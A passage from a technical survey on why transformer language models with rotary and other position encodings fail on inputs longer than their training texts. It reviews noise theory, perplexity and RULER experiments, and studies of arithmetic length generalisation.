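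The next step adds up many waves, whose speeds in RoPE differ by a constant factor from one pair to the next. Waves spaced like this vary almost independently over a long enough stretch. A wave of height 1 has variance ½, so a sum of $h$ of them typically differs from zero by about $\sqrt{h/2}$. If no single wave dominates, a central limit theorem for such widely spaced waves gives the sum roughly the shape of a bell curve.

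In a longer text, slower pairs also complete their turns and add to the noise. Once every pair has turned many times, scores have the same distribution in nearer and farther stretches of text, so a farther token outscores a nearer one about half the time. The ranking of two different keys also becomes close to random. The difference between their scores is a sum of the same waves, so it is negative about as often as positive, even if the first key scored higher at distance zero.

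*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* points out that a fixed number of waves can never give an exact bell curve, because their sum cannot exceed the total of their heights. The limit of one half still holds if every combination of phases occurs equally often in the long run, as it does with Llama 3's base of 500,000. Shifting every wave by half a cycle reverses the sign of the sum, so positive and negative sums are then equally common.

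A small calculation shows how length and base affect the ranking. Suppose a head has 64 pairs, and each adds a wave of height 1 to the difference between two keys' scores. A pair counts as noise if it completes a turn within the text, and each remaining pair contributes a steady 0.3 in favour of the first key.

| Base | Text length | Pairs that complete a turn | Steady lead | Typical noise | Distances where the ranking reverses |
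|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 46 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 32,768 | 60 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 41% |
| 500,000 | 4,096 | 32 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 500,000 | 32,768 | 42 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 7% |

The value 0.3 is arbitrary and the division into noise and steady pairs is crude, but the pattern matches what Du and colleagues describe. Reversals become more common with length, and a larger base makes them less common because it keeps more pairs from turning.

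With a base as large as 500,000, the slowest pair turns by only 0.00014 degrees per token. It can support a steady preference for one key over another, but it is almost useless for distinguishing adjacent positions. Du and colleagues prove that adjusting the base can improve one of these abilities only by weakening the other. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) had earlier derived a minimum base from a related decline in the preference for similar tokens, and *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* later extended Du and colleagues' analysis to pairs with unequal weights.

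Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay exactly the same when a token moves or when another token replaces it. They call this aliasing, although the code has not repeated. The phases differ, but their sums round to the same value. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has only 128 values between 4 and 8, so thousands of distances with scores in that interval would have to share them. Rounding can also damage the code directly. *When Precision Meets Position* reports that RoPE in bfloat16 deviates from purely relative position encoding, and that the errors accumulate as the context grows.

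### How far the noise theory applies to trained models

Models with a large base approach the limit of one half only at very long distances. In Llama 3, the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens to complete its first turn. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* gives a conservative condition under which a pair's average and variance are certain to be within 1 per cent of their noise values. With a base of one million, all 64 pairs meet this condition only beyond about 5 billion tokens. At shorter distances, the important quantity is how fast the error rate rises, which depends on the weights of the pairs.

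Trained models break the assumption that no wave dominates. The large slow coordinates in Llama 2 7B are one example, and Barbero and colleagues found a similar concentration in Gemma 7B. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) report in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that a band with unusually large values consistently appears across several models. Stopping the rotation of all pairs slower than this band had little effect on performance. If a few slow pairs carry most of the weight, they can keep a ranking steady over much longer distances than equal weights would. But when such a pair does turn, the ranking flips for thousands of consecutive tokens rather than at scattered distances.

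A head also needs to pick out particular distances, not random ones, and it can do this because training shapes queries and keys together. If all 64 waves of height 1 peak at the same distance, the score is 64 there and typically within 6 of zero far away. A head can therefore still find a token at a chosen distance after losing the general preference for near tokens.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The unrotated part adds a difference between two keys' scores that stays constant with distance. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* notes that the ranking of keys then need not approach chance as distance grows. The constant difference doesn't help distinguish near from far, because it is the same at both distances. FoPE's first step also produces a constant difference, so both theories give a reason to stop rotating the slowest pairs.

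Du and colleagues tested whether other heads and later layers can correct the errors of one head, and found that models with many heads and layers didn't overcome the limits. Models can also make errors in locating items at short distances. According to *The Position Curse*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentifies the second-to-last line of a two-line piece of code. Yet language models can find a single fact among hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens almost perfectly, so any noise the rotations add at that range doesn't prevent this kind of retrieval.

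### Different predictions at the training length

The two theories differ most clearly in what they predict at the edge of the training range. If partial turns are the problem, a model should work up to its training length and deteriorate soon after, and training on longer texts should let it work at longer lengths. If accumulated noise is the problem, errors should already grow inside the training range, and reaching its edge should make no particular difference. Training on longer texts could then help only by changing the queries and keys, since the waves stay the same.

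The passkey result favours the first prediction. RoPE's accuracy fell from a useful level to zero between 512 and 1,024 tokens. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, doubling the length from 512 lets only five more pairs complete a turn. In the calculation above, the share of distances with reversals would rise from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent, far too little to explain a fall to zero. A gradual decline within a model's trained length would fit the noise theory better, because each pair's phases there have all occurred in training.

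Neither theory explains why the whole-cycle toy model's loss rises beyond the training range. All of its phases appear in training, and because its scores repeat every 512 tokens, the share of distances at which a given ranking reverses stops growing at that distance. Attention dilution may be part of the cause, since it would also affect the model without a position code.

Noise and training length may also act together. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes queries and keys in trained models as two tight, opposing clusters, which give most tokens negative scores and leave the highest score to the attention sink, a token that absorbs attention when a head has nothing to retrieve. On long inputs, the rotations spread the clusters until they overlap, ordinary tokens begin to match by accident, and the sink stops working. The spreading comes from distance, as in the theory of Du and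 colleagues, but whether it does harm depends on training, because a model can generalise to longer texts if the overlap reaches a limit within the training length.

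## Models trained on short texts and tested on long ones

Released language models differ in size, data and many design choices, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the position code. Researchers therefore train small models from scratch that differ only in that code and test them on texts longer than any in their training. A few of these experiments also remove the unseen phases to check whether the failure also disappears.

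### Sine waves, rotations and linear penalties

The first broad comparison, in *Train Short, Test Long*, used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Press and colleagues varied the position code and the training length and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Besides the sinusoidal and rotary codes, they tested two codes without waves. The T5 bias, from Google's T5 model, adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance, and all distant tokens share one number. ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), their own proposal, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

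$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}} - \lambda\,(m-n)$$

The slope $\lambda$ is fixed before training and ranges from 1/2 to 1/256 across the eight heads. In the steepest head, a token 20 places back loses 10 points, which multiplies its share of attention relative to the current token by about 0.00005. In the shallowest head, a token loses 10 points only when it is 2,560 places back.

The table gives the perplexity of models trained on 512 tokens.

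| Position code | 512 tokens | 712 | 1,012 | 2,512 | 12,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 20.05 | 24.86 | 43.54 | 132.41 | 373.17 |
| Rotary | 20.07 | 19.79 | 21.37 | 31.58 | 69.70 |
| T5 bias | 19.65 | 19.10 | 18.79 | 20.41 | 64.94 |
| ALiBi | 19.73 | 19.14 | 18.73 | 18.41 | 18.31 |

The sinusoidal model stopped improving about 20 tokens past its training length and began to deteriorate after 50. The rotary model improved for about 200 extra tokens. The ALiBi model did not deteriorate at any length tested. ALiBi also did better than the sinusoidal code in a larger test, which used models with 1.3 billion parameters. When the text length increased from 512 to 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose from 9.71 to 37.05 with the sinusoidal code and fell from 9.79 to 9.30 with ALiBi.

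Some of these gains come from the way perplexity was measured. Press and colleagues cut the test text into pieces and averaged over every token in a piece. The first tokens of a piece are hard to predict because little text precedes them, and they make up a smaller share of longer pieces. Perplexity can therefore improve with length even if the model doesn't use the extra text. When every prediction had a full-length context, the ALiBi model's perplexity was 17.98 at 512 tokens and 18.3 at 3,072. The extra text did little harm but didn't improve predictions, which fits the falling passkey accuracy that Hua and colleagues found for ALiBi.

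The averaging also makes failures look milder, because half of the predictions in a piece of 1,012 tokens have no more context than the 512 tokens used in training. The sinusoidal model's perplexity at 1,024 tokens was about 44 with averaging, but 204 with full-length contexts.

At 12,512 tokens the T5 bias performs almost as badly as the rotary code, although it has no waves and gives all distant tokens the same number. So a large decline on very long texts is not evidence that periodicity is the problem. The wave-based codes differ in that they fail much sooner after the training length.

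Rotary models also degrade at erratic rates. At about twice the training length, perplexity rose from 20.07 to 21.37 for the model trained on 512 tokens, from 19.33 to 31.17 for the one trained on 1,024, and from 18.57 to 19.50 for the one trained on 3,072. Unfinished turns alone don't predict that order, but the order may be due to chance because the results come from one random seed.

### How much text a prediction depends on

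*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2022) argues that ALiBi works because it hides distant tokens. The paper compares ALiBi with windowed attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent $w$ tokens. Information can still travel further by passing through several layers, up to $12w$ tokens in the paper's 12-layer model.

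Windowed models were trained on 512-token passages from scientific papers. With a window of 40, information can travel at most 480 tokens, and perplexity was 8.27 at every length up to 8,192. With a window of 100, perplexity stayed at about 7.0, even though information could travel 1,200 tokens, farther than the training length. With a window of 160, perplexity rose from 6.41 at 512 tokens to 67.4 at 1,024, and with a window of 320 it rose from 6.04 to 178.

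To explain the difference, Chi and colleagues measured how strongly a prediction responds to small changes in each input token. They defined the empirical receptive field as the number of recent tokens that account for 99 per cent of this response. This field was below 512 tokens for windows of up to 100 tokens, but 1,024 for a window of 160 and 1,536 for a window of 320. After retraining on texts of 1,024 tokens, the model with a window of 160 had a steady perplexity of 6.2 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. On this account, a model extrapolates if its training texts are at least as long as the stretch of text its predictions depend on.

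As Chi and colleagues define it, windowed attention has no position code, and each token attends to at most $w$ others. So the jump to 178 can't be due to new angles or to dilution of attention within a layer. It shows that a third kind of failure, in which later layers receive vectors that combine information from more text than in training, can be just as abrupt.

The same measurement is less conclusive for the wave-based codes. When a rotary model trained on 512 tokens predicts token 2,048, its prediction depends on tokens well before the most recent 512. But the model is already failing at that length, so this wider dependence could be a symptom of the failure. The sinusoidal models show a more specific pattern, in which the prediction depends heavily on token 512 after training on 512 tokens and on token 128 after training on 128. Chi and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to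 the position codes used in training.

They then built a code out of the sinusoidal waves that does extrapolate. The dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors is a sum of cosines of the distance:

$$p_m \cdot p_n = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos\!\left(\frac{m-n}{10000^{2i/128}}\right)$$

Their code, called Sandwich, rescales this sum and adds it to the attention score as a fixed penalty. A model trained with Sandwich on 512-token sequences of web text had a perplexity of 23.5 at 512 tokens and 24.7 at 8,192. With the rotary code, perplexity rose from 23.0 at 512 tokens to 61 at 1,024 and 343 at 8,192.

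Sandwich's slow waves also reach angles on long texts that they never reached in training, but all 64 waves have equal weight, so their sum changes smoothly with distance. On the curve Chi and colleagues fitted, the penalty in the head that penalises distance least grows only from 5.9 at 512 tokens to 8.2 at 8,192. In RoPE, however, training can make a head depend on a few slow waves. This difference, like the normalisation result of Hua and colleagues, suggests that unseen angles do most harm when the score depends heavily on them. Sandwich also favours nearby tokens far more strongly than RoPE does, and a plain logarithmic penalty worked about as well as Sandwich, so the waves may contribute little.

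### Models without a position code

A language model can also work without a position code, because the mask stops each token from attending to later ones. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens and only the first carries a mark, the result is $1/t$, which indicates position. This signal is coarse. It differs by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between 1,000 and 1,001.

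In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues trained models without explicit positional codes from scratch on reasoning-like tasks. These models extrapolated better than those with any of the explicit codes tested.

Absolute codes, which give each position its own vector, did badly in the comparison. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the vectors for later positions never appeared in training. When training includes every vector, absolute codes do better than no position codes. Since only the training differs between the two cases, this is good evidence that unfamiliar codes cause failures. However, copying a string of twice the training length failed either way, so familiar codes aren't enough for every task.

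*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) extended the comparison to ordinary text, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model with no position code, trained on 2,048-token sequences. The model extrapolated further than TinyLlama, a similar model with RoPE, but its perplexity still rose beyond the training length. RoPE's rotation angles can't have caused that rise, because the model doesn't use them.

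### Clusters and the attention sink

The experiments above show that RoPE fails, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the attention heads. To find out, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues inspected Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*. All three models have the opposing clusters of queries and keys described earlier, which make most attention scores negative. The attention sink, usually the first token, gets the most attention because its key vector is unusually short, which keeps its score close to zero.

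For example, if 1,000 ordinary tokens each score −8 and the sink scores 0, the sink receives 75 per cent of the attention. If rotation raises ten of those tokens to +2, the sink's share drops to about 1 per cent, and the head mixes in information from tokens unrelated to the query.

Wertheimer and colleagues calculate how far rotation spreads the keys in a very long text. They assume that all keys point in one direction before rotation, with a share $\alpha_k$ of their length in pair $k$, where the squares of the shares add up to one. They measure a cluster's tightness by the largest singular value of the matrix of keys, which is greatest when the keys all lie along one line. Rotation multiplies this value by a factor that approaches

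$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \max_k \alpha_k$$

The factor is 0.71 if all the length is in one pair and 0.09 if it is spread equally across 64 pairs. In the second case, the cluster becomes a nearly even cloud around the origin.

The limit doesn't depend on the training length, but the behavior of the trained models does. Up to that length, rotation pushes the queries and keys further apart on average. Their alignment starts to rise only past about 2,000 tokens in OLMo and 8,000 in the other two models, their training lengths. In Llama 3, the sink's share of attention is stable up to 8,000 tokens, then falls sharply towards zero. The share stays roughly constant when computed from the same vectors before rotation. Training evidently arranges the clusters so that rotation is harmless over the distances in the training texts.

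These measurements don't prove that losing the sink causes the failure, because both could result from the new angles. Wertheimer and colleagues trained no model that restores the sink while keeping those angles.

### Removing the unseen phases

Wertheimer and colleagues went on to train models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096. The models of each size had the same architecture and data, and differed only in the position code:

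- **RoPE** has a base of 500,000, which leaves about half of its pairs with unfinished turns.
- **High-frequency RoPE** has a base of 652, so every pair completes at least one turn in training.
- **HalfRoPE** rotates half of the coordinates at the usual speeds and leaves the others unrotated.
- **RoPE-ID** (for "in distribution") also rotates half of the coordinates, but with periods from 32 to 2,048 tokens, so every rotating pair completes at least two turns.

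They also tested RoPE-ID with temperature scaling, which counteracts dilution on texts of $n > 4096$ tokens by multiplying every attention score by $(1 + 0.1\ln(n/4096))^2$. At 16,384 tokens this factor is about 1.3.

The table gives average accuracy (%) on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes several kinds of needle-in-a-haystack retrieval and word counting.

| Position code | 1B: 4k | 1B: 8k | 1B: 16k | 3B: 4k | 3B: 8k | 3B: 16k |
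|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| High-frequency RoPE | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| HalfRoPE | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID, scaled | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

Ordinary RoPE fails between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with the 1B model's score on the easiest retrieval task falling from 100 per cent to zero. High-frequency RoPE shows no such sudden drop, which supports the view that unfinished turns cause it. On LongBench, a set of tasks with real documents, the 1B model's score fell from 11.8 at 4,000 tokens to 11.0 at 16,000 with high-frequency RoPE, and from 14.6 to 8.7 with ordinary RoPE.

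But high-frequency RoPE is poor at retrieval even within its training length. The 1B model solved the easiest retrieval task only 42 per cent of the time at 4,000 tokens, a length at which it had seen every phase in training. Its score on short commonsense questions was almost the same as ordinary RoPE's (45.8 against 46.3), so the damage is specific to retrieving distant information. The noise theory of Du and colleagues would predict this, because no slow pair is left to support a steady preference for the right content.

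HalfRoPE has the opposite problem. Its unrotated half preserves such a preference and gives it the best scores at 4,000 tokens. But its slow pairs still reach angles not seen in training, and at 8,000 tokens it fails as completely as ordinary RoPE. RoPE-ID avoids both problems, and its scores decline much more slowly.

Without temperature scaling, the 1B RoPE-ID model loses 25 points between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and with scaling it loses 8. Scaling leaves every angle unchanged, so dilution, not periodicity, accounts for about two thirds of the 25-point loss. Wertheimer and colleagues didn't report high-frequency RoPE with scaling. Scaling might have slowed its decline too, but it couldn't have raised its score of 16.0 at 4,000 tokens, where the scaling factor is one.

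Models can also avoid the sharp drop in performance beyond the training length without retraining. YaRN, which rescales a trained model's angles at test time, brought the ordinary 1B RoPE model to 30.3 at 16,000 tokens.

Further runs with the scaled 1B version of RoPE-ID show that covering every angle is not enough:

| Setting | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of coordinates rotate, slowest pair makes two turns | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
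| Slowest pair makes one turn | 36.1 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| A quarter of coordinates rotate | 41.6 | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| An eighth of coordinates rotate | 46.3 | 35.1 | 2.2 |

One turn takes a pair through every angle, yet a second turn nearly doubles the score at 16,000 tokens. Wertheimer and colleagues explain that the slow pairs are still correlated with each other after one turn. Every individual phase has occurred in training, but many of the combinations of phases found at longer distances have not.

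The last row shows a collapse by 16,000 tokens even though every rotating pair makes two turns in training. Wertheimer and colleagues suggest that a model with too few rotating pairs learns to infer position from a gradual drift in its vectors, which doesn't carry over to longer texts. If so, a model can fail outside its training range because of a position signal it learned on its own.

### Repeating positions on purpose

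A designer can avoid the problems that new positions may cause by reusing positions from training. Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, do this in layers where each token attends only to the most recent 256 tokens. Their Periodic RoPE (P-RoPE) numbers positions from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0.

Restarting the count causes an error at the boundary. A query at position 260 gets the number 4, so a key at position 250 appears to be 246 tokens ahead of it instead of 10 behind. Harmonic Periodic RoPE (HP-RoPE) removes the error by giving each pair a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, from 48 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. Because 246 ahead and 10 behind differ by 256, they then produce the same rotation.

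This code repeats exactly every 256 tokens, but the repetition is harmless because the window never contains two tokens with the same code. To use tokens from before the window, the model relies on two of its eight layers, which attend to the whole text and have no position code.

Huo and Li trained small models on 768-token sequences and tested them at 16,000 tokens. On held-out training data, perplexity was 62.9 with ordinary RoPE in the window layers, 8.1 with P-RoPE and 7.2 with HP-RoPE. In a passkey test, where the model had to pick the right number out of eight, models with either periodic code scored 99 to 100 per cent, while those with RoPE scored 13 to 14 per cent, close to chance. Because P-RoPE did as well as HP-RoPE despite its boundary error, Huo and Li attribute the retrieval result to the hybrid architecture with a periodic code in its window layers.

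The RoPE version also has the hybrid architecture, so that can't be the whole explanation for the gap. New angles can't explain it either, because the window layers never compare tokens more than 255 apart, and all those distances occur in training. RoPE's scores depend only on distance, so with exact arithmetic the relative rotations would be the same at 16,000 tokens as at 768. The gap might come from rounding errors at large positions or from some other difference in how the baseline was run. Until the cause is known, we can learn little about unseen phases from the comparison.

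### Strings with a simple rule

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because the experimenter knows what information each one requires. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained five-layer models to decide whether a string follows a rule. Training strings had at most 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. For each setting they trained 15 models, using five random seeds and three learning rates.

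Researchers began by comparing ordinary RoPE with a version whose pairs repeat after a whole number of positions. They proved that models with this periodic version can learn, in principle, exactly those rules that combine two kinds of fact: whether something occurred earlier in the string, and what remainder a position leaves when divided by a fixed number. One such rule is that the string must have even length, and another is that it must consist of "ab" repeated.

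In its best runs, the periodic version classified every test string correctly under both rules. Ordinary RoPE did not do so with any of seven bases between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{12}$, and its best accuracy on even length was 52 per cent, close to guessing. Repetition helps here because Jerad and colleagues chose periods that suit the rules. A periodic sinusoidal code can also express both rules in theory, but training did not find a solution, and the models scored only 50 per cent on each rule.

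A non-periodic rule shows the effect of unseen phases more clearly. To decide whether a string starts with "a", a model only needs to attend to the first symbol, however far back it is. The table shows the average length up to which models made no mistakes. The speeds are based on the usual division of the model's 64 coordinates among its eight heads, which gives each head four pairs.

| Base | Speeds of the four pairs (radians per symbol) | Average longest perfect length |
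|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 205 |
| $10^4$ | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 147 |
| $10^8$ | 1, $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ | 293 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-9}$ | 403 |
| No position code | none | 470 |

The standard base of 10,000 does worst and exposes the most pairs to new angles. Its third pair, for example, covers 23 degrees in 40 symbols and 286 degrees in 500. With a base of 1, every pair completes a turn every six or seven symbols, so none has unfinished turns, but performance is only somewhat better. With a base of $10^{12}$, three of the four pairs barely rotate, and performance approaches that of a model with no position code. This ordering matches the results of Wertheimer and colleagues, who found that unfinished turns hurt performance most but constant rotation also hurt it. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of around 100 symbols for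 most bases, so the smaller differences between bases are uncertain.

The best base also depends on the task. When the string had to contain "a" followed directly by "b", a base of $10^{12}$ did worse than a base of 10,000. Recognising adjacent letters requires precise position information, and with the larger base only the fastest pair still provides it.

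## Models trained on small numbers and tested on larger ones

Wrong answers to sums are often easier to diagnose than wrong words in a text. If a model is off by exactly 3,000, an explanation has to account for that number. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on short sums, tested them on longer ones and studied the mistakes. Some have also built periodic number codes into models.

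### Modular addition and the clock algorithm

The best-understood periodic code that a network has learned by itself comes from modular addition, a task without large numbers. The total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed modulus, so with a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned, now known as the clock algorithm.

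With a modulus of 7, a clock hand that advances 51.4 degrees per step points to 257.1 degrees for 5 and 205.7 degrees for 4. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the angle for 2. The network holds cosines and sines, not angles, so it has to multiply them. With $w = 2\pi/7$,

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

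To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, the network computes $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ with $w = 2\pi/7$. These come to −0.22 and 0.97, which correspond to an angle of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.62. A second frequency, three times as high, gives those neighbours −0.90. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer only 0.40, so using several periods helps separate the correct answer from the others.

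This task can't test extrapolation to larger numbers, because the vocabulary has one token for each number from 0 to 6 and all of them occur in training. The test set contains only held-out pairs, which are new combinations of familiar phases, and the network handles them well. There is no token for 7, and if there were, its correct code would be the code for 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the clock algorithm in language models that add ordinary numbers, but those numbers don't wrap around at a modulus.

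### Errors that look like repetition

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. Each digit was a token, and zeros filled the unused places, so 349 became 00349. They reversed the digits of each answer because models learn addition faster when the units come first. The model solved almost all new three-digit sums, but its accuracy on longer numbers was zero throughout training.

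The wrong answers followed a strict rule. The model answered 1,054 to 1,349 + 2,705, which is the correct answer to 349 + 705. A six-layer model trained on multiplication answered 32,768 to 3,128 × 4,256, which is 128 × 256. Xu and colleagues compared the models' answers with a formula for every pair of numbers below 10,000 and found a perfect match. For addition, the formula is

$$\hat f(a,b) = (a \bmod 1000) + (b \bmod 1000)$$

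The model reduces each operand but not the total, since otherwise it would have answered 54.

The model in this experiment receives 1,349 as separate digits, and the 1 in the thousands place is a token that appeared many times in other places during training. The model has no code that repeats every 1,000 steps, although such a code would produce exactly these errors, because 1,349 would have the same code as 349.

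A sinusoidal position code isn't the cause either. *It Ain't That Bad* doesn't specify its position code, but it uses NanoGPT and MinGPT, two small public implementations that use a learned table with one vector per position rather than sine waves. A follow-up by the same group, described below, states that its models used a learned table and finds the same formula.

The simpler explanation is that the thousands digit was always zero in training, so a model that ignored it would fit the training data as well as one that adds correctly. When Xu and colleagues changed only the thousands digits of an input, the probabilities for each digit of the answer stayed almost the same.

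They also varied which digit was always zero, and the models ignored whichever place carried no information in training. A model trained on numbers ending in zero ignored the units digit at test time, so it would treat 349 as 340. A model trained with zeros in the tens place ignored the tens digit. A repeating code can't explain these results, because a code that repeats every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps keeps the units digit and loses the larger ones.

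The result held for three model sizes, two training set sizes, test numbers of up to seven digits, and answers written in the normal order. It resembles an unseen phase in that the network receives the information but was never trained to use it, although no angle is involved.

### A formula for the accuracy of wrong models

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turned this explanation into a theory. According to the theory, a model with an absolute position code that is trained on $n$-digit numbers learns to add $a \bmod 10^n$ and $b \bmod 10^n$. The digit in place $n+1$ of the answer is only ever a carry of 0 or 1 in training, so training doesn't teach the model to write a larger digit there, such as 7.

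The theory makes a sharp prediction for modular addition. Let $k$ be the sum of the parts that the model discards, so that its total is too small by $k \cdot 10^n$. The answer modulo $p$ is still correct if $p$ divides that error. This happens for one value of $k$ in every $p/\gcd(p, 10^n)$, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, so on long numbers

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\gcd(p, 10^n)}{p}$$

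For $n = 4$ and $p = 150$, the greatest common divisor is 50 and the predicted accuracy is one third. The table compares the prediction with the accuracy (%) of models trained on four-digit numbers.

| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits | Predicted for long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
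| 101 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 100 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| 201 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

This explanation also fits the scores of zero accuracy. With six-digit numbers, the two discarded parts add up to at most 198, so $k$ can't be a multiple of 201. With seven-digit numbers it can be, and accuracy rises to 0.5 per cent.

The models for 100 and 101 have probably learned much the same thing, yet the model for 100 appears to extrapolate perfectly and the other fails almost completely. The model for 100 succeeds because the digits it ignores don't affect the answer. Good results on longer numbers are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule, at least when the task allows it to ignore the new digits.

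### Relative positions

If models fail on longer numbers because they weren't trained on the extra digit positions, a code based on the distance between digits should help, because the rule for adding one column is the same in every column. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared absolute codes with relative ones, which learn a vector for each distance between tokens. All the models trained on numbers of up to five digits and solved five-digit sums perfectly, but their accuracy (%) on longer numbers differed greatly. The universal transformer in the table reuses the same weights in every layer.

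| Position code and model | 6 digits | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, best model | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative, base transformer | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative, large transformer | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative, large universal transformer | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

To test whether carrying caused the difference, Jelassi and colleagues trained models to add each column separately and drop the carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Models with the absolute code still failed, scoring 5.3 per cent at six digits, while those with the relative code scored 78 per cent at 20 digits.

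In this test, Jelassi and colleagues put the padding after each number, so the first five digits from the left occupied the trained positions. On longer numbers, the absolute model usually predicted those five correctly and failed on the digits to their right. Xu and colleagues put the padding in front, and their models got the digits on the right correct. The digits a model gets wrong therefore depend on where the padding is, which is hard to reconcile with a repeating number code.

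A result on addition modulo 100 complicates this account. A model with absolute position codes, trained on five digits, scored 99.5 per cent at six digits and 73.3 per cent at ten. Only the last two digits matter in this task. If each number is padded at the end, those digits would occupy positions that held no digits in training, yet the model could evidently make some use of those positions. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that absolute codes fail largely because the length of the answer changes, which it doesn't in modular addition.

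Relative codes also have limits. One model solved 57 per cent of 20-digit sums, and nearly all its errors occurred in sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, usually among the first two. The 2024 theory also attributes the failures of relative codes to long chains of carries, but for training on five digits it predicts a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, whereas the models in the table fail on at least 79 per cent of 20-digit sums. Xu and colleagues cite these experiments as support for the theory, which assumes unlimited training, but the experiments support only the direction of its predictions.

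Multiplication was much harder. Whichever position code they used, no models exceeded 17 per cent accuracy when the longer operand grew from five digits to six, and all scored zero at seven. Jelassi and colleagues then added 50 examples with a 35-digit operand to a training set of 5,000, a method they call priming. Accuracy on products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers rose to almost 100 per cent. With ten times as many long examples, a model with an absolute position code reached 95 per cent.

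More training can't fix a code that repeats, so the success of priming, which adds a few long examples to the training data, is further evidence that repetition doesn't explain the failure. But priming with 35-digit numbers helped only at 35 digits, and priming with even lengths didn't help with odd ones.

### Lining up the digits

Abacus embeddings, proposed in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), number the digits of each operand starting from the units, so digits with the same place value share a position vector wherever they appear in the text. During training, the count starts at a random offset, so short numbers also train position vectors that only longer numbers would otherwise use.

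With Abacus embeddings, a 16-layer model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers. RoPE alone extrapolated poorly on this task, and adding Abacus embeddings improved it. The embeddings helped more when combined with FIRE, a position code in which the model learns how attention should vary with distance.

In 2024, Cho, Cha and colleagues proposed position coupling, which uses a similar idea and gives matching digits of the operands and the answer the same position number. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) extends this work to sums with more operands. Its theoretical construction gives each token a two-part position code.

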